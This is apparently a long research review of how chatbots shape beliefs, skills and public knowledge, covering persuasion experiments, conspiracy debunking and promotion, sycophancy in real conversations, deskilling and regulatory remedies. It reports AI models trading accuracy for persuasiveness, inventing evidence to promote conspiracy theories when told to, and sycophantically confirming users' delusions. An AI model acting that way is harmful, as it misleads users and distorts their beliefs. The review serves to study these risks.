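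Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of making models more persuasive. In one, they trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This is the best-of-n method that Gao and colleagues studied, with persuasion as the score. It raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which is probably the 51% gain that the paper's abstract reports. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

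By comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, or 15% of the 10.6-point baseline that Hackenburg and colleagues give for leading models. Scale therefore looks like the weaker influence, but this depends on the model. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, the reward model added only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8, less than the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. The best evidence that post-training matters comes from two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. They were apparently the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive.

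Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. Most of the changes that made a given model more persuasive also made it less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
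| Larger open models with the same post-training | +1.8 per tenfold increase in computing | Higher |

Telling the most persuasive models to use facts and evidence also made their claims less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

These figures suggest that the loss of accuracy comes from optimizing for persuasion rather than from greater capability. The reward model only selected which replies people saw and left the underlying model unchanged. Larger models with the same post-training were more persuasive and more accurate.

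More capable models were not always more accurate, though. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a much weaker model released over two years earlier. The GPT-4o update also complicates any simple explanation, since OpenAI presumably did not train it to change political opinions. Training a model for something else, such as users' approval, may also make it less accurate. Every chatbot in the study was used to persuade, so the figures don't show how accurate the same models are when someone simply asks a question.

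False claims don't seem to be what makes chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Its accuracy was 62% with that instruction and 78% without it, so people who talked to the instructed model heard about twice as many true claims (at least 15 instead of at most 8) and about four times as many false ones (at least 9 instead of about 2).

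### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human persuaders. The preprint, first posted in June 2026 and since revised, covers 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them by 4.6 points more than that. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

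The chatbots' advantage seems to have come from speed. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took roughly 95 seconds to write 54. Chatbots limited to human length and speed made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

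People were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with the feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were. In the earlier formula for uncaught errors, e(1 − c), c is the share of errors people catch. If c is already close to zero, a more convincing style cannot lower it much further, and the number of false beliefs depends mainly on how many errors the system makes. However, c was probably somewhat higher than the correlation suggests, because a person can doubt a single claim without accusing the speaker of lying.

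The 2026 experiments do not settle whether persuading people still makes models less accurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. In the experiments on opinions, every model had the same instructions to provide information, so the results cannot show whether a model would have been more accurate with different instructions.

These experiments also measured attitudes, and most of the change faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

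### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The ability to produce many relevant facts quickly can also correct people's false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to explain a result they published in 2024. In the earlier experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a chatbot then argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and the drop was essentially unchanged two months later.

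Participants in these studies rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they are that a particular statement, usually a false one, is true. These ratings are much closer to a measure of understanding than opinions about policy are, because the statements are either true or false.

The new experiments changed one feature of the conversation at a time, using a GPT-4 model and 1,290 Americans:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
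|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI avoids facts and reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may have mattered a little. Encouragingly, the version that only tried to inform people worked about as well as the standard version, which suggests that developers don't need to optimize for persuasion to correct false beliefs.

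A second experiment used GPT-5.2, a newer model. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points. The newer model may not explain the larger fall, because the researchers recruited the two samples separately and changed other parts of the procedure. A fair test of capability would randomly assign people in the same experiment to one model or the other.

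The method also works on conspiracy theories too new to have many published rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The comparison groups discussed an unrelated topic with the AI or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, participants were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories in some analyses but not in others.

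### The same method used to mislead

A chatbot that can argue people out of a false belief might be just as able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in a paper now titled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The researchers measured people's beliefs and the accuracy of the chatbot's claims.

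With the standard version of GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9, which is not a significant difference. The accurate case had some advantage in producing large changes in belief. With a version of GPT-4o that had lost its safeguards, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But in both experiments people rated the AI that promoted the theory as having stronger arguments and more new information, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have preferred the chatbot that misled people.

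The effect was also easy to undo, at least immediately. People who talked with the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and then had a second conversation that corrected its false claims, ended up believing the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start.

Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims it made when promoting conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. GPT-4o's ability to debunk conspiracies hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which it started assembling accurate facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy. But even when it promoted the conspiracy, it was only 64% as effective as before.

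The remaining effect shows a weakness in judging a chatbot by the accuracy of its claims. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A chatbot can mention a real government experiment from the 1950s but leave out that it ended. The listener may then draw a false conclusion, even though a fact-checker who rated each claim separately would find almost nothing wrong.

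The final experiment gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when debunking one. Gemini made the most false claims (89%) and raised belief the least, while Claude made the fewest of the three (41%) and raised it the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results fit the earlier finding that lying more does not make a chatbot more persuasive.

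GPT-5.2, by contrast, followed the instruction to promote conspiracies in only 21% of conversations and argued against them in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. All four models were highly capable, so capability alone does not explain the difference. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers have to design this resistance deliberately.

People were more reluctant to spread conspiracies than to believe them. Participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while none of the models that promoted it raised that share by more than 9 points. If people behave the same way with real posts, the overall effect on public beliefs might therefore favour accuracy, even if debunking and promotion change private beliefs equally.

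### When people do the checking

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers decided which side the AI would take. No researcher makes that choice for someone checking a claim at home, and the tool may mislead them without anyone intending it. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, for example, searching online raised belief in false news.

DeVerna and colleagues reported a similar problem with AI in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). The model they tested correctly identified 90% of the false political headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that the model mislabeled as false, and more likely to believe false ones that it labeled as uncertain. This experiment and Aslett's both measured beliefs directly.

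The model was an early version of ChatGPT, so its error rate no longer applies to current models. Better models could remove one of the two harms by mislabelling fewer true headlines. The other harm may last longer, because even an excellent fact-checker will sometimes be unsure, and some readers may take "unsure" to mean "possibly true" when they would otherwise have dismissed the headline.

The experiments with GPT-5.2 show that a current model can correct false beliefs, but they did not test whether people can use it to sort true headlines from false ones. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, comes closer to ordinary use and concerns knowledge itself. Judging by its title, chatbots inform people about politics, but no better than the internet searches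 they are replacing.

### Ordinary conversations

Most people use chatbots outside experiments, without anyone having told the chatbot to change their minds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's consumer service. Claude models graded each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

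About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, as when the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

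The most common cause was sycophantic agreement, and outright invention was rare. A user would voice a suspicion, for example that colleagues were conspiring against them. The AI would confirm it, and the user would build on that confirmation. A model with more factual knowledge will not necessarily do better, because it has no independent information about the user's colleagues.

These rates are uncertain. When the researchers compared the grader with human judges, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. That is a loose standard, since a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all conversations except those the humans rated "severe". Because these events are so rare, even small errors could distort the rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.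 The rates could also be too low, because users who came to believe something false may never have mentioned it, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Potential for distortion became more common, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released more capable models. But the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Different kinds of users may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

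Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training directly on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested a less direct method by generating 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit problematic answers. They then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among the replies. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the rate of distorting answers.

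None of this shows whether chatbots make people's beliefs less accurate on balance, because the study counted conversations that might mislead people but not those that corrected a mistake. If, say, 1 conversation in 2,000 leaves someone with a false belief and 1 in 100 removes one, corrections would outnumber new false beliefs by 20 to 1. Even then, the people harmed may lose far more than the others gain, particularly if they act on a delusion.

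### Which kinds of power improve accuracy

A simple formula connects the accuracy of a chatbot's claims to its effect on people:

Gain in understanding = n × b × [a − h(1 − a)]

Here n is the number of claims, a is the share that are true, b is the share people believe (true or not), and h is the harm of a false belief relative to the benefit of a true one. The formula assumes that every claim is new to the listener and does not account for true facts used to mislead.

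A more convincing chatbot has a higher b, which multiplies the result without changing its sign. People gain from a more convincing chatbot if its accuracy, a, is greater than h/(1 + h). This threshold is one-half if a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good (h = 1), and two-thirds if it does twice as much (h = 2). Suppose the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 25 claims at 62% accuracy when instructed to use facts, and 10 claims at 78% accuracy without those instructions. With h = 1, the two conversations are worth about the same, 6.0b and 5.6b. With h = 2, the conversation with the instructions is worth −3.5b, so people would have been better off without it, while the other is worth 3.4b.

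Optimizing more strongly for persuasion raised b or n and usually lowered a. Increasing scale while keeping post-training the same raised both a and b, which helps people if the claims are accurate enough to begin with. Telling a model to use only accurate arguments raised a. It also made the model much less convincing when it promoted falsehoods but hardly less convincing when it corrected them. None of the experiments varied reach.

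## Does reliance weaken human skill and public knowledge?

Skill and public knowledge need separate evidence because either can weaken without the other. If everyone stopped doing long division, people could lose the skill, but textbooks would still explain it. The public record can also stop growing if people stop writing down what they work out, even if they remain as capable as ever.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

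The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about skill in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. When engineers automate a plant, its operators still have to do the tasks the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so years of monitoring may turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. Operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has gone wrong.

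Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily tell when the computer is wrong. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned to run it by hand, but their successors won't have that practice. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

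This is a reversal in skill, but the plant may still become safer. Suppose an operator handles 100 faults a year by hand, including 5 hard ones, and mishandles 10% of the hard ones, which makes 0.5 serious mistakes a year. An automatic system then takes over everything except one hard fault a year, and the operator, now out of practice, mishandles 40% of those. The operator is four times as likely to mishandle a hard fault, but serious mistakes have fallen to 0.4 a year. As with uncaught errors, the total number of mistakes depends on whether the system improves faster than its users' skills decline.

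### More automation against less

Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation is how much of a task the system takes over. A medical system that draws attention to abnormal symptoms has a low degree, one that recommends a treatment has a higher degree, and one that also administers the treatment has a still higher degree. The degree can rise without the system becoming more accurate. These experiments are unusually relevant to reversal because they compared more automation with less, not only automation with none.

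Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while it worked (0.51 on average, from 16 experiments) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine). The loss seemed greatest when the extra automation chose what to do instead of only analysing the situation (−0.90), but that average appears to rest on two experiments, both by teams that included Onnasch and one of her co-authors. The method also records only whether a difference was statistically significant, so it can't show how much worse people became.

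Most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. Some probably did badly because they had not been following what was happening when the system failed. That is a danger of automation, but it can appear within minutes, whereas the decline in skill Bainbridge feared takes much longer.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and those four show little sign of the trade-off. For example, the degree of automation made no significant difference to air traffic controllers' performance, either in routine work or after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. More automation did not change the operators' routine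 performance, but it improved their awareness of what the plant was doing.

### Learning with a chatbot

Students who use AI before mastering a subject risk never acquiring the skill at all. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomized trial in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints without revealing the answer. The control group had only textbooks and notes.

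All the students then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

| | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Test score without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

If the control group averaged 60 marks out of 100, a 17% drop would put the GPT Base group at about 50. Those students had apparently relied on the chatbot instead of learning to solve the problems themselves. A school that judged the two chatbots only by practice work would have approved of both. GPT Tutor prevented almost all of the harm, but its users learned no more than students working from their notes, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems.

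Both chatbots used GPT-4, so the difference came from how the researchers had set them up, not from the model's capability. The experiment can't show the effect of a better model, which might leave students less to work out for themselves or give them fewer wrong answers to copy.

Adults learning to program with AI show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz right after the tasks, this group averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. People who had the AI write the code learned least. Those who asked it for explanations, or asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, did much better.

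Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. The Turkish experiment is better evidence on this point because the researchers decided who got hints and who got answers. Still, the two results are consistent with each other and with the meta-analysis's suggestion that people cope better with a breakdown if the automation had left the choice of action to them. In each case, people kept more of the skill when they still had to take the decisive step themselves. If that is right, a chatbot can give a learner a lot of information without doing harm, as long as it leaves out the part the learner is trying to master.

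These people learned less over a few hours than they would have without the AI, but none of them had forgotten anything. The results don't show whether they caught up later.

### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres used the software on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

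Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

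However, the comparison was not randomized. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison.

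The examinations with AI make this explanation harder to dismiss. In earlier trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, detection with AI should have been around 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier, though that difference was not statistically significant. The numbers are consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas. They are also consistent with the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead, that some of AI's apparent benefit in trials comes from comparing it with doctors whom regular exposure to AI has made worse.

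Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. It would be surprising for people with decades of practice to lose a fifth of their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Attention could return much faster than a lost skill, and a doctor might recover it just by knowing that the software would stay off for a month.

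*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in detection without AI after endoscopists at one centre began using it. The study followed them for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. The doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. The study was not randomized either, and the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, which can't be right because all the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

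The two results leave both the size and the direction of the effect uncertain. A convincing test would randomly assign centres to adopt the software at different times and keep measuring what their doctors find without it. It would also need to compare more and less accurate versions of the software to look for a reversal.

### The "enrichment paradox"

A recent mathematical model predicts that skill will collapse once AI becomes good enough. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe human capability H, the share of tasks that people delegate D, and AI capability K, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

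Change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Change in D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

People gain skill from the tasks they still do and lose it in proportion to what they delegate. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too. The small constant ε lets someone with no skill start learning again, and the other Greek letters set the speed of each process. This model concerns what people can do themselves, unlike the model in which accurate advice depletes shared knowledge.

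In simulations of 100 people, average capability ends above 0.80 when K is below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90 and 0.05 when K is 0.95. Park and colleagues therefore put the critical threshold at a K of about 0.85. They estimate K by dividing AI models' scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If they are right, AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago.

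The number 0.85 depends heavily on where the simulation starts. With the paper's baseline settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and γ = δ = 0.5), the equations have a tipping point beyond which delegation leads to more delegation. The tipping point falls smoothly as K rises, from about 27% of tasks delegated at K = 0.5 to 9% at K = 0.85 and 3% at K = 0.95, with no jump at 0.85. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.80 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, which puts them close to the tipping point for K = 0.85. When Park and colleagues start the same equations at a capability of 0.95 and delegation of 2%, they report that capability stays near its maximum for every K below 1.

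They also claim strong support from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. They fitted the first equation to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it accounts for 94.6% of the variation with only three parameters. But they used each country's internet adoption for D, and K does not appear in the first equation, so the fit would be the same if the threshold were 0.5 or did not exist. More data of this kind would not help, because the data contain no measure of how capable AI was. The data also end in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in late November of that year.

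The close fit is weak evidence even about the internet. Most of the variation in such data is between countries. Finland, for example, scores far above Indonesia in every round. Suppose countries' averages have a standard deviation of 50 points, and each country's scores vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 10. A model that simply predicted each country's average in every round would account for 2,500/2,600, or 96%, of the variation.

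Counting only three parameters also favors the equation. It needs a starting level for each country, and 15 more parameters would add about 69 to its BIC, a score that penalizes complexity and is better when lower. Its BIC would rise from 521 to 590, well above the two rival models' 541 and 547, unless choosing the starting levels freely greatly improved the fit. On the average for rich countries, which provides only seven data points, the equation beats an ordinary logistic decline by 1.7 on a similar score, a margin too small to choose between them.

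Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting from Bastani's students, the Polish endoscopists, airline pilots and users of satellite navigation. But the students had learned less than their classmates, which is different from forgetting. For the pilots, the researchers treat a 38% failure rate on a task as a 38% loss of capability. PISA scores also fell less than their model predicted, and they took this as further support, arguing that tools like calculators are in the safe region. This makes the model difficult to test, because both a large fall and a small one would count as support.

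Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible is partly a miscalculation. They say that if AI disappeared after people had lost all their skill, capability would take about 2,000 time units to reach 0.5. With the same settings, the first equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up once it has begun. Total delegation takes about as long to reduce capability from 0.80 to 0.05. People in this model can relearn, but they stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating to an AI that is better than they are.

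Practice helps in the simulations, but less than the headline figure of "92% more capability" suggests. At K = 0.9, people required to do a fifth of their tasks without AI fall from a capability of 0.80 to 0.31, rather than to 0.16 without the requirement.

Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" and name two ways to test it. Researchers could look for a sudden drop in skill as AI improves, and check whether skill fails to recover after they take the AI away. Bainbridge had the same underlying worry, that people practise less as the tool gets better, and it remains plausible even if there is no threshold.

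### Questions that people no longer post

Shared knowledge can shrink even if everyone's skills stay intact. When a programmer asks for help on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, she leaves a page that others can find. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may learn just as much, but the exchange stays private.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) measured this change in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. Stack Overflow's activity could have fallen for many reasons, so they compared it with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. They chose Russian and Chinese programming forums because users there had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative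 to these sites. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites will have used ChatGPT too.

ChatGPT seems to have displaced valuable posts as well as repetitive ones. If the missing posts had only duplicated questions already answered, the fall would matter little, and the average quality of the remaining posts should have risen. Suppose 60 of every 100 posts are routine and earn 1 vote each, while the other 40 are original and earn 4 each, for an average of 2.2. If 25 routine posts disappear, the average rises to 2.6. If 25 posts disappear at random, it stays at about 2.2. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in votes, and experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers. Votes are an imperfect guide, though, because the people who cast them may also have changed.

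A drop in new posts reduces the stock of useful answers only gradually. For example, if a site has 1,000 useful answers and a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year, users must add 100 a year to keep it level. If they add only 75, the stock falls to about 900 after five years and eventually settles at 750. Programmers could still get better help than before, since a chatbot can draw on the old answers. The shortage would appear first in answers about new software that few people have discussed in public.

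ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia is harder to measure, because ChatGPT can imitate almost any article. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Liang Lyu and colleagues, compared articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write with articles that did not. Among popular, newly created articles, reading and editing fell more for the similar ones after ChatGPT's release. This comparison removes anything that affected all articles equally, such as a general decline in web browsing, but it would also miss part of ChatGPT's effect if ChatGPT led people to use Wikipedia less for every subject.

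People who stop reading Wikipedia may get the same facts from a chatbot, so a fall in readership does not necessarily mean that people know less. The fall in editing is more worrying, because chatbots and Wikipedia's remaining readers both depend on somebody keeping the articles correct.

Both studies concern early versions of ChatGPT, and researchers can't simply repeat them for the much stronger systems of 2026. Chinese programmers now have capable chatbots of their own, and chatbots are no longer weak at mathematics, so the forums that once served as comparisons may have lost posts for the same reason as Stack Overflow. A new comparison between Stack Overflow and those forums could show a small difference even if AI had greatly reduced public contributions to all of them.

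## Should the system be limited or given a different aim?

The remedy depends on how a system causes harm, and a remedy for one kind of harm may do nothing about another or make it worse. If a feed harms people because it is designed to maximize clicks, its designers can give it a better aim. But when a community stops learning because its members get good advice, there may be no better aim to give the system, since the advice is already what people want. Limiting the system can also do harm. Suppose a health chatbot is right 95 times in 100 and its users catch a fifth of its errors. Someone who fears that people will stop learning might want to reduce its accuracy to 85%, but uncaught errors would then rise from 4 in 100 answers to 12.

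This table gives the likely effect of six remedies under each account. Most entries are inferences from the models, because researchers have tested few of the remedies on real users.

| Remedy | System optimizes the wrong thing | Convincing errors escape checking | Accurate advice depletes knowledge | Sources adapt to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate advice | No help | Harmful | Helpful | Little effect |
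| Weaker optimization | Helpful past the turning point | Helpful if the system was trained on approval | Little effect | Little effect |
| A better aim | Helpful up to a point | Helpful if the aim is correctness | Harmful if advice gets more accurate | Sources copy whatever the new aim rewards |
| Required practice | Little effect | Helpful if people learn to spot errors | Helpful | Little effect |
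| Visible sources and uncertainty | Little effect | Helpful if people use them | Little effect | Helpful if sources can't fake a good record |
| Separate systems | Little effect | Helpful if people compare answers | Harmful if people share less | Helpful |

### Making advice less accurate on purpose

In the depletion model of Acemoglu and colleagues, better advice about people's own cases leads them to learn less, which leaves the community with less general knowledge. The three researchers therefore consider a regulator who adds random error, or noise, to the advice:

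1/effective precision = 1/original precision + 1/precision of the noise

To bring advice of precision 5 down to 1.5, the regulator adds noise with a precision of about 2.1. People with less precise advice have more to gain from working on the problem themselves, so they make more effort. In the earlier worked example, long-run effort is about twelve times as high at precision 1.5 as at precision 5, and the long-run payoff is 0.78 instead of 0.59.

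The full proposal has two phases. The first is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, meaning AI that tailors its recommendations to one person's situation or acts for them. This forces people to rely on their own learning, which rebuilds public knowledge. The second is a permanent cap that limits AI advice to the accuracy that is best in the long run. The MIT Stone Center summary calls both phases necessary "in general", but the paper derives the policy only for the case where general knowledge can collapse. Even in that case, a community with enough knowledge can skip the moratorium. A moratorium also cannot restore knowledge that has already fallen below the tipping point that exists without AI.

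People who need advice now would be worse off under this policy. Suppose that, in the same example, advice of precision 5 arrives while public knowledge is still at its original level. With no regulation, about 940 people in 1,000 judge both the general matter and their own case correctly. With the cap, about 850 do, and during a moratorium, about 690. The cap leaves people better off only after about nine generations, or 45 years if a generation is a cohort of trainees that turns over every five years.

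Acemoglu and colleagues measure welfare as an average over an endless future, so temporary losses like these carry no weight, and a moratorium of two hundred years is as good as one of ten. A government that cared at all about its present citizens would want a higher cap and a shorter moratorium, or neither policy.

A regulator would also struggle to find the right cap, because nobody has measured the quantities that determine it. Kallel and El Louadi point out that studies of newly introduced AI tools measure people's short-run response, which may differ greatly from their response once professional norms have adapted. Where knowledge can collapse, setting the cap too high could be disastrous. As people share knowledge more widely, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, where α describes how quickly effort becomes burdensome. With α = 1.2, that fraction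 is 83%, so a cap set 20% too high would be at the point of collapse.

Enforcement may be the hardest part. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no developer wants to degrade its own product, that one that did so alone would lose customers to rivals, and that countries leading in AI have little interest in a cap. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so regulators would find a cap hard to define and hard to verify across borders. And if a chatbot added fresh noise to each answer, a user could raise the effective precision from 1.5 to about 3.2 by asking four times and averaging the answers.

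Kallel and El Louadi see more promise in rules for particular professions or in warnings like those on medicines. They prefer to improve how people pool what they learn, which raises welfare in the model without denying anyone advice. Robbins, who wants to pay senior experts to maintain public knowledge, also objects to "throttling" AI when a society could support that knowledge directly.

### Ranking by judgment and agreement

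Changing the aim is a more natural remedy for feeds. A platform could ask users the next day which posts were worth their time, train a model to predict their answers, and rank posts by those predictions instead of by clicks. This would give more weight to what people think on reflection. Milli and colleagues, who compared Twitter's engagement algorithm with a chronological feed, also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other political side, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers. People can say whether they enjoyed a post or felt informed by it, but they often can't tell whether it was true.

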